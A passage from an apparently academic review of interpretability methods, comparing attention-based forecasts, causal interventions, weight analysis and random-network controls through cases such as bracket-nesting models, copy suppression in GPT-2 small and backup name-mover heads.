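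To forecast which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end-of-string token, where the model gives its answer. They call position j a *violation* if o(j) < c(j). In "())(" only the third bracket is a violation. With a(j) for the attention on position j, a head *tracks violations* on a string if some threshold t separates the two kinds of position, in either direction:

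a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j), or a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) ≥ c(j)

A head that does this on at least 80 per cent of the strings containing both kinds of position counts as *hierarchical*. Nearly all hierarchical heads belonged to one of two types. A *violation-detecting* head consistently favours the violations. A *sign-matching* head favours violations if the last bracket is a violation and the other positions if it isn't. On "())(", a violation-detecting head would attend to the third bracket and a sign-matching head to the other three. Sign-matching heads were much more common.

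Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings followed the nested rule on most new strings. About a third of the models that followed the nested rule had no such head. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that transformers can check nesting with almost uniform attention, so a model doesn't need one. Here attention is used to predict how a model will behave on new strings, whereas the 2019 dispute was about whether attention weights explain a single prediction.

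Those figures are for the models Li and colleagues used to develop the idea. They also tested forecasts on models they had held back. They scored these forecasts by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen nested model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind, and is 0.5 for guessing.

| Information used | Held-out models, familiar training settings | Held-out models, unseen training settings |
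|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the forecaster had already seen models with the same settings, the settings predicted behaviour better than the attention patterns did. The attention patterns were the better predictor only for a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the sample. The general statistics, which do not use the idea of a violation, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads in both columns, so the forecasts alone do not show that Li and colleagues' account of the heads is right.

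### A head that works against the rule it predicts

Li and colleagues next made every head in a model attend equally to all earlier tokens. In models with violation-detecting heads, this weakened the nested rule on new strings, as expected if those heads help carry out the rule. In models with sign-matching heads, it strengthened the nested rule, so these heads suppress the rule even though both types of head predict it. Flattening one head at a time or replacing each attention pattern with its average had smaller effects in the same directions.

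A head can predict success even if it lowers a model's score. Suppose some training runs produce a mechanism for nesting that adds 3 points to the right answer's score on new strings, and the same runs usually produce a by-product head that subtracts 1 point. Models with the head score 2 and models from the other runs score 0, so the head predicts success. Ablating it raises the score from 2 to 3. Li and colleagues suspect that sign-matching heads are either by-products of this kind or heads that malfunction on new data. These heads could do harm by attending to the wrong brackets. All the new strings contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head, by definition, attends to the brackets that break no rule and not to the ones that prove the string is badly nested.

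An appendix qualifies the ablation result. Li and colleagues had sorted the heads by how they behaved on new strings, but a forecaster has only familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings switch to favouring violations on new ones. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to weaken the nested rule. The experiment therefore establishes that a pattern can predict a rule while working against it, but not that the forecasts made from familiar strings relied on such patterns.

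The results on familiar strings are a bigger problem for the view that interventions should settle the conflict. Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on these strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and a model's loss of accuracy on them correlated only weakly, at 0.24, with its change in accuracy on new ones. A researcher who ablated only on familiar data would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. They conclude that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

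Li and colleagues repeated the study on 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. A model can again follow either of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the auxiliary of the main clause. These are the same word in the training sentences, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" They looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences, and found at least one in 59 of the 79 models.

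Of those 59 models, 76 per cent followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and these made up 85 per cent of all the models that followed it. That means about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right 67 per cent of the time. Finding the head raises the probability that a model follows the rule modestly, to 76 per cent, and not finding the head lowers it to about 40 per cent. Ablating the heads barely changed performance on new sentences, which rose by 0.2 percentage points with one method and fell by 0.7 with the other, and every model stayed perfect on familiar sentences. Li and colleagues therefore call the reversal in the bracket models a proof of existence, and do not present it as a general result.

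### Instrumentalism and the comparison with genetics

Li and colleagues defend their approach as a form of *instrumentalism*. Instrumentalists hold that a theory's job is to predict what we will observe, whereas realists hold that a successful theory describes things that exist, such as quarks. Li and colleagues treat the hierarchical structure they attribute to a network as part of the researcher's model of the network, justified if the model's predictions come true. They want to find the algorithm that the network follows, and they treat its internal patterns as traces of that algorithm, which may play no part in carrying it out.

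Li and colleagues also ask why interpretability should have stricter standards of evidence than other sciences. Geneticists, for example, have used correlation to link red hair to how people respond to painkillers. Experiments on genes can mislead; for instance, editing genes with CRISPR can activate p53, a tumour suppressor, and experimenters may then unknowingly select cells with a defective p53 response. Li and colleagues see no reason why isolating one mechanism should be easier in a highly nonlinear network.

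Intervening on a network is in one respect easier than intervening on a cell, because an experimenter can rerun the network with a single change, which no biologist can do with a cell. The comparison is fairer for the effects downstream of the change, which are harder to control. The genetic example is more useful for showing when a non-causal sign can be trusted. Dyeing a patient's hair wouldn't alter the dose she needs, but the correlation between hair colour and dose is still useful to an anaesthetist, as long as whatever connects the two traits is also at work in the anaesthetist's own patients.

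*Feature salience* (2026) states the general condition. If a common cause C produces both X and Y, X will keep predicting Y in a new setting as long as the links C → X and C → Y both hold there. For the bracket models, C is the training process, which shapes both the heads and the rule. Forecasts from heads should therefore hold for models trained in a similar way and may fail for others, which fits the drop from 0.85 to 0.73 when the training settings were new. The condition also explains why a good predictor may be useless for control. A developer who added sign-matching heads to a model, hoping to teach it the nested rule, would probably make it worse.

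### Why one model is not enough

The forecast in the bracket task is the share of models with the head that follow the nested rule. Nobody can estimate that share from one model, just as a doctor could not have discovered the link between red hair and painkillers from one patient. In the question-formation task, the main auxiliary in familiar sentences is also the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to it is equally consistent with either rule. Li and colleagues had to compare many models to learn that such a head is a sign of the main-clause rule.

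Someone with a single model could train sibling models for it. This is practical for bracket models, whose whole population needed about 25 hours on one modern GPU, but for a large language model it would take a prohibitive amount of compute. Alternatively, she could use a regularity that others have found in other models. She would first have to work out which component of her model corresponds to the one in theirs, and it is unclear how. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, asks what it means for circuits in two different models to do the same thing. Li and colleagues add that in larger models individual heads matter less and random variation between training runs has less effect, so a forecaster has smaller differences to learn from. Li and colleagues also knew in advance which rules their models might follow, and nobody knows this for a real model.

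One way round the shortage of models is to test a few models on many problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that does this with olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict from the model's internals and behaviour whether it would still succeed on altered versions of the problem. With at least eight models and 150 training problems, the organisers expected about 1,200 labelled examples. Their first baselines, on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, show that prediction is much harder here than in the bracket task. A probe on the last token of the problem was right 58 per cent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The margins of error were 7.5 and 10 points, so the probe may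 not have beaten chance.

### Prediction from causes within one model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) present the best evidence on the other side in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to predict which of its answers would be correct after the inputs changed. They argue that the best predictors under such changes are the features the model uses to reach its answers.

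Their method starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm behind a task. In one task, for example, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds, so somewhere it should compute whether the price exceeds the lower one. To find where, Huang and colleagues use Distributed Alignment Search, a form of activation patching that learns which directions to patch. It takes a *base* input and a *source* input and replaces only the part of the base activation that lies in a subspace defined by a matrix Q:

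h′ = h_base + QᵀQ (h_source − h_base)

Training adjusts Q until the model's output matches what the hypothesised algorithm would give if that one variable had changed. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that produce this match.

All of this happens on familiar data. Huang and colleagues offer two ways to predict whether the model's answer to a new input is right. In *counterfactual simulation*, they take the subspace's value from the new input, patch it into several familiar inputs, and check how reliably the outputs change as the algorithm requires. If the model has computed the variable properly, its value should have the right effect in other contexts too. In *value probing*, they train a classifier to read the variable from the subspace and use the classifier's confidence as the score. Value probing needs interventions to find the subspace but not to make a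 prediction.

Huang and colleagues tried five tasks and changed the inputs in two ways for each. The table gives AUROC for one of the two changes per task. AUROC here is the probability that a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one. For methods tested in several variants, the table gives the best result.

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe outside the causal subspace | Probe on the causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
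|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price in range? New currency format | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Who received the object? New language | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| Facts about people and places, new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

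Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten comparisons and improved average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. The two probe columns are more relevant here because they apply the same observational method in different places. The probe on the causal variable did clearly better in the first three rows and no better in the last two. Huang and colleagues had only a partial account of the mechanism for those last two tasks. The exam questions, for instance, cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format. The researchers acknowledge that needing a good hypothesis about the task is a limitation.

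Huang and colleagues also found that a subspace with a causal role does not always predict correctness well. Some subspaces in early layers had high interchange accuracy but were poor predictors. The researchers think the model computes the variables in these subspaces easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested the same methods on two larger models. Each model wrote programs and then gave a yes-or-no judgement of whether each program was correct, and the methods were used to predict when that judgement was right. After a change of programming language, a probe on the causal subspace scored 0.73 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe and 0.64 for the model's confidence. Its average lead over the best non-causal method for each pair of languages was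 small but statistically significant, at 0.04. No causal method had a significant lead for gpt-oss-20b. When the methods were trained on one benchmark and tested on another, none transferred reliably.

Campos and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. On Qwen3-Coder, reading the subspace predicted errors as well as intervening through it did, while random subspaces of the same size did much worse. The interventions had helped by identifying which subspace to read. On gpt-oss, they did not do this in some layers, where the subspace controlled the verdict but did not help predict whether it was right. Swapping the subspace between two inputs changed the verdict as intended more than 90 per cent of the time, yet a probe on it predicted errors no better than a probe on a random subspace.

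Sensitivity to intervention can itself predict whether a model's answer is correct. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) measures how large an internal disturbance an answer can withstand. Correct answers withstood larger disturbances than incorrect ones on every model and dataset tested, but the difference was only weakly predictive for individual answers, with one AUROC of 0.62 for Qwen2.5-7B.

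### Do the two results conflict?

The methods of Li and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues answer different questions, so neither could replace the other. Li and colleagues compare many models and forecast which rule a model will apply to new inputs before anyone has run them. Huang and colleagues follow one model and need to run each new input before they can say anything about it. Whether a model contains a hierarchical head is a single fact about that model, so users cannot identify its wrong answers from that alone. A score for one answer does not predict how a model will treat a whole class of untried inputs.

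Huang and colleagues claim that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour, and that these features must contribute causally to its success. Sign-matching heads are a counterexample to the second part, because the bracket models use them and follow the nested rule less well as a result. The heads in the question-formation models may be a counterexample to the first part. They predict the rule, though only modestly, and ablating them has no measurable effect, but another component could have compensated for the loss.

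Both of these counterexamples compare different models, so Huang and colleagues could restrict their claim to predictions within one model. Even then, the claim is too strong. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B distinguishes true from false statements in several domains, including logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on all the domains together worked well in each of them. But steering along the domain-general direction, which predicted most broadly, made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, whereas steering along domain-specific directions made it better.

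Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a similar gap in GPT-2 small, an early and much smaller language model, on the task of naming who received an object. SAE features for particular names still detected those names when he reworded the prompts, but ablating them had a much weaker effect. A monitor built on these features could have kept working, but using them to change the model's answers would have been much less effective.

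Huang and colleagues' claim holds up only as good advice about where to look. In their experiments, many features predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but only a few still did after a change, and those few were largely the same features that had causal effects. A researcher who has one model and labelled examples only from familiar data cannot pick out the durable features by their accuracy, because too many are accurate. Causal tests give her another way to choose, although the results on code suggest that the gain may be small and may not appear in every model. If she has labelled examples from several domains, as Ying and colleagues did, she can directly select features that predict correctness across them.

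Forecasts across models do not have to rely on observation either. In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use activation patching to measure how consistently a network's internal representations respond when one part of the input changes. They prove that a high score on training data limits how much worse the network can do on new combinations of familiar parts. *Inside-Out*, a study of vision transformers, derives two measures from causally extracted circuits, one for choosing between models and one for monitoring a single model as its data change. Their correlations with actual performance were higher than those of existing measures by an average of 11.0 and 45.3 per cent, respectively. The existing measures are based only on outputs, so the comparison does not show whether attention patterns would have forecast performance just as well.

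A researcher could test this directly with the bracket models by scoring each model on familiar strings only, once by its attention patterns and once by its ablation effects, and seeing which score better predicts the rule the model follows on new strings. The ablation score would start at a disadvantage because ablation changed so little on familiar strings.

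## The case for requiring weights, activations and interventions to agree

Some researchers doubt that either observational or intervention evidence should take precedence in general. They think weights, activations and interventions each mislead in their own way, so a claim about what a component does needs support from all three. A disagreement between them is a finding about the network, and researchers have to explain it before drawing a conclusion.

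*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces the failures to two sources. Observational methods suffer from underspecification, which means that many different classifiers fit the same activations equally well. Interventions suffer from overdetermination, as with u2 and u3 in the three-unit network. Simpler probes reduce underspecification, but only more varied interventions can deal with overdetermination.

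The same network shows why it matters to use different kinds of intervention. Suppose a researcher looks for the circuit by keeping some units and zeroing the rest. Keeping only u2 reproduces the output perfectly, and so does keeping only u3 or keeping both. If she prefers the smallest circuit, u2 and u3 tie, and choosing either one leaves out half of the mechanism. But if she sets u2 to 1 while x is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the explanation that includes only u3 predicts 0. Setting u3 to 1 rules out the u2 explanation in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both units.

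The general rule is simple. Let μ be a set of tests and Z(μ) the set of explanations that pass all of them exactly. Then

if μ ⊆ μ′, then Z(μ′) ⊆ Z(μ)

Adding tests can rule out explanations but can't introduce new ones. This is the best formal argument for combining kinds of evidence, though it covers only explanations that fit perfectly, which accounts of real language models rarely do. It also doesn't show which tests to add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that finding interventions that distinguish between rival mechanisms in a large network is an open problem. Reading the weights is one way to get ideas for such interventions.

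### Reading a head from its weights

Four matrices define an attention head, but Elhage and colleagues point out that they act in pairs. The attention pattern depends on W_Q and W_K only through one product, and what the head writes depends on W_V and W_O only through another:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ · W_K

W_OV = W_O · W_V

To express these products in terms of words, one multiplies them by the embedding W_E, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding W_U:

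QK circuit = W_Eᵀ · W_QK · W_E

OV circuit = W_U · W_OV · W_E

Each result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry in the *QK circuit* scores how strongly a head at one token attends to another. Each entry in the *OV circuit* shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token.

Suppose an attention head helps to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It puts 0.5 of its attention on "keep" when the current token is "in", and 0.8 when the current token is "at". Attending fully to "keep" adds 2 to the logit of "mind" and 1 to the logit of "bay".

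| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| keep … at | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

The head favours "mind" in both rows, although "keep at mind" is not English. Changing the numbers won't fix this, because the head's output from attending to "keep" doesn't depend on the word it attends from. One can therefore predict this mistake from the weights without running any text. Elhage and colleagues often found such mistakes in the weights of one-layer models.

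These tables are an exact account only of very simple models, with one attention layer and no MLPs. In deeper models a head also reads what earlier components have written, so the token embeddings no longer describe its whole input. The tables are also so large that researchers have to summarise them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an OV circuit has 2.5 billion entries. One summary uses eigenvalues. A head that copies, raising the logit of whatever token it attends to, should have mostly positive eigenvalues in its OV circuit. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' models were copying. But they warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it reads. They also note that a head may have a weight of zero for a token only because another head already handles that token, so redundancy can mislead researchers who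 read weights as well as those who ablate.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of agreement concerns L10H7 in GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, both numbered from zero). It belongs to a group of attention heads that puzzled earlier researchers because they work against the right answer. For example, given "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", these heads lower the logit of "John", the correct next word.

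*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) proposes that L10H7 stops the model from repeating itself. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" simply because it has just appeared. The head then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, leaving "war" as the top prediction.

This hypothesis makes two predictions about the weights. In the OV circuit, each token should strongly lower its own logit. McDougall and colleagues found that for 84.70 per cent of GPT-2's tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that the circuit lowered most. In the QK circuit, a head that attends to *predicted* tokens should attend most to a token when the model is about to produce it. To test this, they used each token's unembedding vector, instead of its embedding, on the query side. The matching token got the highest score in 95.72 per cent of cases. GPT-2 uses the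 same matrix to embed and unembed, so the head might merely have been attending to repeats of the current token. When they used the current token's vector as the query instead, the match became much weaker.

They then checked activations on ordinary web text. When the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24 per cent of cases. They also sampled from the 5 per cent of completions on which the head had the largest effect. In 80 per cent of the sample, all three steps were visible: the model was predicting a word from the context, the head attended to that word, and the head lowered that word's logit.

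For the intervention, they deleted everything the head does *except* copy suppression. From the contribution of each token that the head attends to, they kept only the part that lowers that token's own logit, and they did so only for the 5 per cent of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that moment. They replaced the other contributions with averages. To measure the damage they used the KL divergence D, which is zero when the model's predictions are the same as before:

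share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head ablated)

The hypothesis accounted for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect overall, and 88.1 per cent for the 1 per cent of completions where ablating the head did the most damage. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1 per cent of the effect, and restricting only where it reads from preserved 95.2 per cent. Most of what the hypothesis misses is therefore in what the head writes.

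This explains the earlier puzzle. In the sentence about John and Mary, the name the model is about to copy is correct, so suppressing it makes the prediction worse. In ordinary text a copied word is often wrong, so the head improves the model's predictions overall. Someone who ablated the head only on sentences like the one about John and Mary would have called it harmful, based on an accurate measurement. We can even predict from the weights how the head will respond if an earlier copying component is removed.

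The three kinds of evidence agree less closely on where the head attends than on what it writes. In the main ablation, McDougall and colleagues used the model's actual predictions, not the QK weights, to choose which tokens to keep. A version closer to their reading of those weights preserved less of the effect, and they acknowledge that their simplified QK circuit doesn't fully represent how the head works. They also don't explain when the head suppresses strongly and when it suppresses weakly. In 2023 they believed their account of this one head was the most complete account of any component in a language model.

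### A head whose output later heads erase

*Direct logit attribution* is the usual name for McGrath and colleagues' way of measuring direct effects, which skips all later layers. It assumes that whatever a component writes to the residual stream stays there until the end. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that this is false for L0H2, a head in the first layer of the four-layer language model GELU-4L.

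They tracked how much of the head's output b was present in the residual stream a at each later point:

projection ratio = a·b / ‖b‖²

The ratio is 1 if all of b is present and 0 if none is. It rose to about 1 when L0H2 wrote its output and stayed there until the third layer's attention heads, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer write in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they cancel about 91 per cent of its output. To test whether those heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the information that the six heads move. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on what L0H2 writes.

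Because of this clean-up, direct logit attribution gives two misleading results. L0H2 appears to promote certain words, and the six later heads appear to oppose them. Janiak and colleagues wrote several prompts to show this, including "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model's first choice is "bottom", and L0H2 appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But when they fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead, its apparent contribution stayed the same. For the heads with the largest apparent contributions on the same prompts, this test changed those contributions greatly. If L0H2 appears to favour "bottom" whatever the text is about, that can't be how the model reached its answer here.

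L0H2 might still slightly promote "bottom" on every text. On a sample of training texts, the six heads cancelled an average of 61 per cent of L0H2's apparent contribution to the gap between the two leading words. More than a third remained, which later layers might erase or the output might reflect. The example shows that the attribution can be badly inflated, but it covers only one head of one small model.

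An ordinary ablation of L0H2 wouldn't have revealed the erasure either. It would also have removed whatever the layers in between read from the head, so it might have had a large effect for an unrelated reason. Janiak and colleagues found the erasure by comparing what different heads write, and confirmed it by cutting the connection between them. They recommend that anyone who uses direct logit attribution also use activation patching, and test on prompts with different correct answers so that a constant contribution averages out.

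### Screening by attention and confirming by ablation

Nobody can study every head of a large model as closely as McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, describes a cheaper procedure, which uses observation to choose candidates and ablation to test them. It begins by measuring how varied a head's output is. If σ_i are the singular values of the head's outputs over many examples, then

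p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

participation ratio = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

The ratio is about 1 for a head that always writes in the same direction, and it grows as the head's outputs spread over more directions. Xu then selects heads that attend much more to the position the task requires than to an average position. Finally, Xu ablates the selected heads together and compares the damage with that from ablating the same number of other heads in the same layers.

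One test used a model with 51 million parameters and 128 attention heads, trained on simple stories. Some training passages contained a secret code that the model had to recall later. As the model learned to recall the code, the participation ratio of four first-layer heads rose from about 2 to more than 20. These heads attended to the code 42 to 95 times as much as to an average position.

| First-layer heads ablated | Accuracy at recalling the code |
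|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| The four selected heads | 15.1% |
| Four other heads | 84.7% |
| One selected head at a time | 59.6% to 83.1% |
| All 16 heads | 12.9% |

The comparison with other heads shows that the damage depended on which four heads were removed. Ablating the four heads only one at a time would have made three of them look nearly irrelevant.

The procedure can confirm only the components that its first steps select. Xu trained the same model again from a different random start, and the measure of variety selected four heads in the last two layers. Ablating them lowered accuracy from 52.6 to 27.3 per cent. Ablating the four first-layer heads from the original run, which the measure did not select this time, lowered it to 25.1 per cent. The only random comparison for this run used heads from the last two layers, so the damage from ablating the first-layer heads may not be specific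 to those four. Still, a good result for the selected heads doesn't show that the procedure has found every head that matters.

Ablating a single random set of heads can also be a misleading control. When Xu did this in Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, accuracy on a copying task rose from 4 to 36 per cent. Eight further random sets gave an average accuracy of 8 per cent, with results ranging from 0.65 to 28.3 per cent.

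Xu's companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), therefore uses ten random sets for each comparison. It applies the procedure to Pythia 1B and two other models that use about a billion parameters at a time. One task is to name who received an object, as in the sentence about John and Mary. In another, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating the five heads that best fit each attention pattern. Brackets give the mean and standard deviation for random heads.

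| Heads selected for attending to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's name | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| The giver's name | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
| The first year | −69 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −1 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −5 (0.0 ± 0.1) |

Heads with the same attention pattern can evidently play different roles in different models. Xu sorts the outcomes into five kinds: primary cause, secondary cause, correlate (the pattern is there but the heads don't drive the answer), interferer (the model does better without the heads) and null. But Xu calls OLMo's recipient heads a secondary cause even though their effect is less than one standard deviation from the random average, which is a null result by the paper's own thresholds.

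Some of the apparent null results come from the choice of metric. In OLMoE, ablating the heads that attend to the giver's name leaves accuracy unchanged, because the recipient's name still has the higher logit, but it reduces the recipient's lead from 3.95 logits to 0.95.

In one task, the model reads where two people live and must then name one person's city. In Pythia, Xu selected five heads that attend to the right city, and ablating them *raised* accuracy from 49 to 86.4 per cent. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text, whatever the text said, and only secondarily to the city. When Xu excluded heads of this type and selected again, ablating the new set lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, as one would expect of heads that do the task. In OLMo, however, the same exclusion removed the heads that mattered. Three of the five original heads there helped, one did harm and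 one did nothing. Xu advises ablating the selected heads both individually and together. Both are necessary, since ablating heads individually hid most of the effect in the secret-code model.

### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the scans with the standard methods of the time. Regions of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to human emotions because the researchers ran thousands of statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

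The equivalent for a neural network is to apply an interpretability method to a copy of the model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Let T be the method's score on the trained model, such as a probe's accuracy, and T_b its score on the b-th of B random copies. Then

p = (1 + number of copies with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks seldom do as well. Twenty copies are enough for p to fall below 0.05. Hewitt and Liang's control task randomises the labels to test whether a probe is too flexible, whereas randomising the network shows how much of a probe's success depends on what the model has learned.

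The paper reports three experiments with 100 random copies each. In the first, probes on the language model BERT distinguished positive from negative film reviews well above chance at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on random copies. In the second, probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The third tested whether Pythia-160M encodes the locations of places. Here the random copies kept the trained token embeddings, which predicted latitude and longitude fairly well, with an R² of about 0.45 (where 1 is a perfect prediction). Random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than that, so the model had added some geographical structure.

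A probe that fails this test may still be reading real information. Much of the information that identifies a word's part of speech is in the word itself and survives a pass through random layers. Failure counts against the claim that the model itself computed the property, which may not matter to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. Passing the test doesn't show that the model uses the property. Interventions need such controls too. The paper cites studies in which circuit searches and other causal methods produced plausible explanations of random networks.

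### When a readable direction is also the one in use

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives a geometric explanation of why probes and interventions sometimes disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked whether models trained on both images and text use what they learned from images when they solve problems in words. For each model, they subtracted the average representation of images from the average representation of text, then removed the resulting direction while the model worked on text alone. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at one layer lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points but raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6.

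They propose three measurements. *Concentration* is the share of an activation h that lies along a direction a of length one:

c(a) = average of (h·a)² / ‖h‖²

A direction's share of the activations can be a misleading guide to its importance. In Chameleon-7B, the direction accounts for only 0.14 per cent of the variation between activations at the layer where removing it does the most damage. In BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, one direction accounted for around half of each activation in some layers, but most of that was an offset that was the same for every input.

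*Alignment* asks whether the direction that a probe reads is the one the model uses:

A(a) = |cos(a, u)|

BAGEL has separate pathways for interpreting and generating images. In the interpreting pathway, a probe on the text-minus-image direction was right 73 per cent of the time, but removing the direction did not harm spatial tasks in particular. The direction lay close to the one in which the activations vary most, which seems to serve many tasks. Removing the 16 main directions of variation lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on logical tasks. In the generating pathway, the corresponding text-minus-image direction lay further from the main directions of variation, and removing it hurt spatial tasks 16.8 points more than logical ones.

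*Semantic location* is the contrast from which a researcher derives the direction. For the larger Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues first derived the direction from the model's table of token embeddings or from artificial image tokens, and removing it had no selective effect at any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When they derived it again from real images passed through the model's own image processor, removing it hurt navigation 33.2 points more than logic, so the earlier null results came from testing the wrong direction.

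These measurements explain disagreements better than they predict them. Computing the alignment requires u, and finding u requires an intervention. In practice, Zhang and colleagues often use the direction of greatest variation instead. Semantic location involves trying candidate directions until one has a selective effect, which can happen by chance. When they have several candidates, they therefore test the selected direction on new examples. In Chameleon-30B, one direction found by contrasting navigation with logic passed that test only narrowly, with an effect of 6.28 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 12.37.

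### Where the three views part

The explanations in these cases mostly came from better interventions, which someone could cite as a reason to let interventions decide. Janiak and colleagues cut a connection between heads, Xu ablated heads individually, and Zhang and colleagues removed a better-chosen direction. But they used observations to choose those interventions, and for L10H7, examining the weights also explained why an accurate ablation result gave the wrong impression of the head. A more serious objection to requiring agreement is that few components have been studied this much, so an auditor who requires it will often have to withhold judgement.

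Researchers can interpret a null result from an intervention in three ways. Those who let interventions decide take it as evidence that the model doesn't use the component as claimed. Those who judge a component by its predictions think it may still predict as well as before. Those who require agreement draw no conclusion until they have checked for faults in the intervention and for backup components that could have compensated.

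All three groups accept that a positive result shows the component can influence the behaviour on the inputs tested. Those who judge by prediction also want a successful forecast on new inputs, and those who require agreement want evidence from the weights and activations that explains the effect.

Researchers who judge by prediction consider it sufficient if it holds on unseen data. Those who let interventions decide expect prediction to fail without a causal basis. Those who require weights, activations and interventions to agree accept prediction for monitoring a model but not for explaining one.

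Those who let interventions decide think an audit needs to show that changing the suspected mechanism changes the behaviour. Those who judge by prediction think it needs a forecast with a known error rate, and those who require agreement think it needs an account of the mechanism that fits all the evidence.

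## When removing a component changes little: was it idle?

An ablation may change nothing because the component is idle, meaning that nothing downstream depends on it, or because other components compensate for its absence. The three-unit network contained both cases. Researchers have known since 2022 that components of language models can compensate for the loss of others, but they still disagree about what the compensating components are doing.

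### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first well-documented case comes from GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for all the heads the model uses to name who received an object, as in the sentence about John and Mary. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56. Three *name-mover heads* appeared to produce the answer. These heads put 59 per cent of their attention on the right name, and their weights copied almost any name they attended to.

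Removing these heads should therefore have ruined the answer. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all three with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people, the score fell by only 5 per cent. They then searched the damaged model for heads that directly affected the output, found new ones, and called the eight strongest *backup name-mover heads*. In the intact model, four had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured the wrong name.

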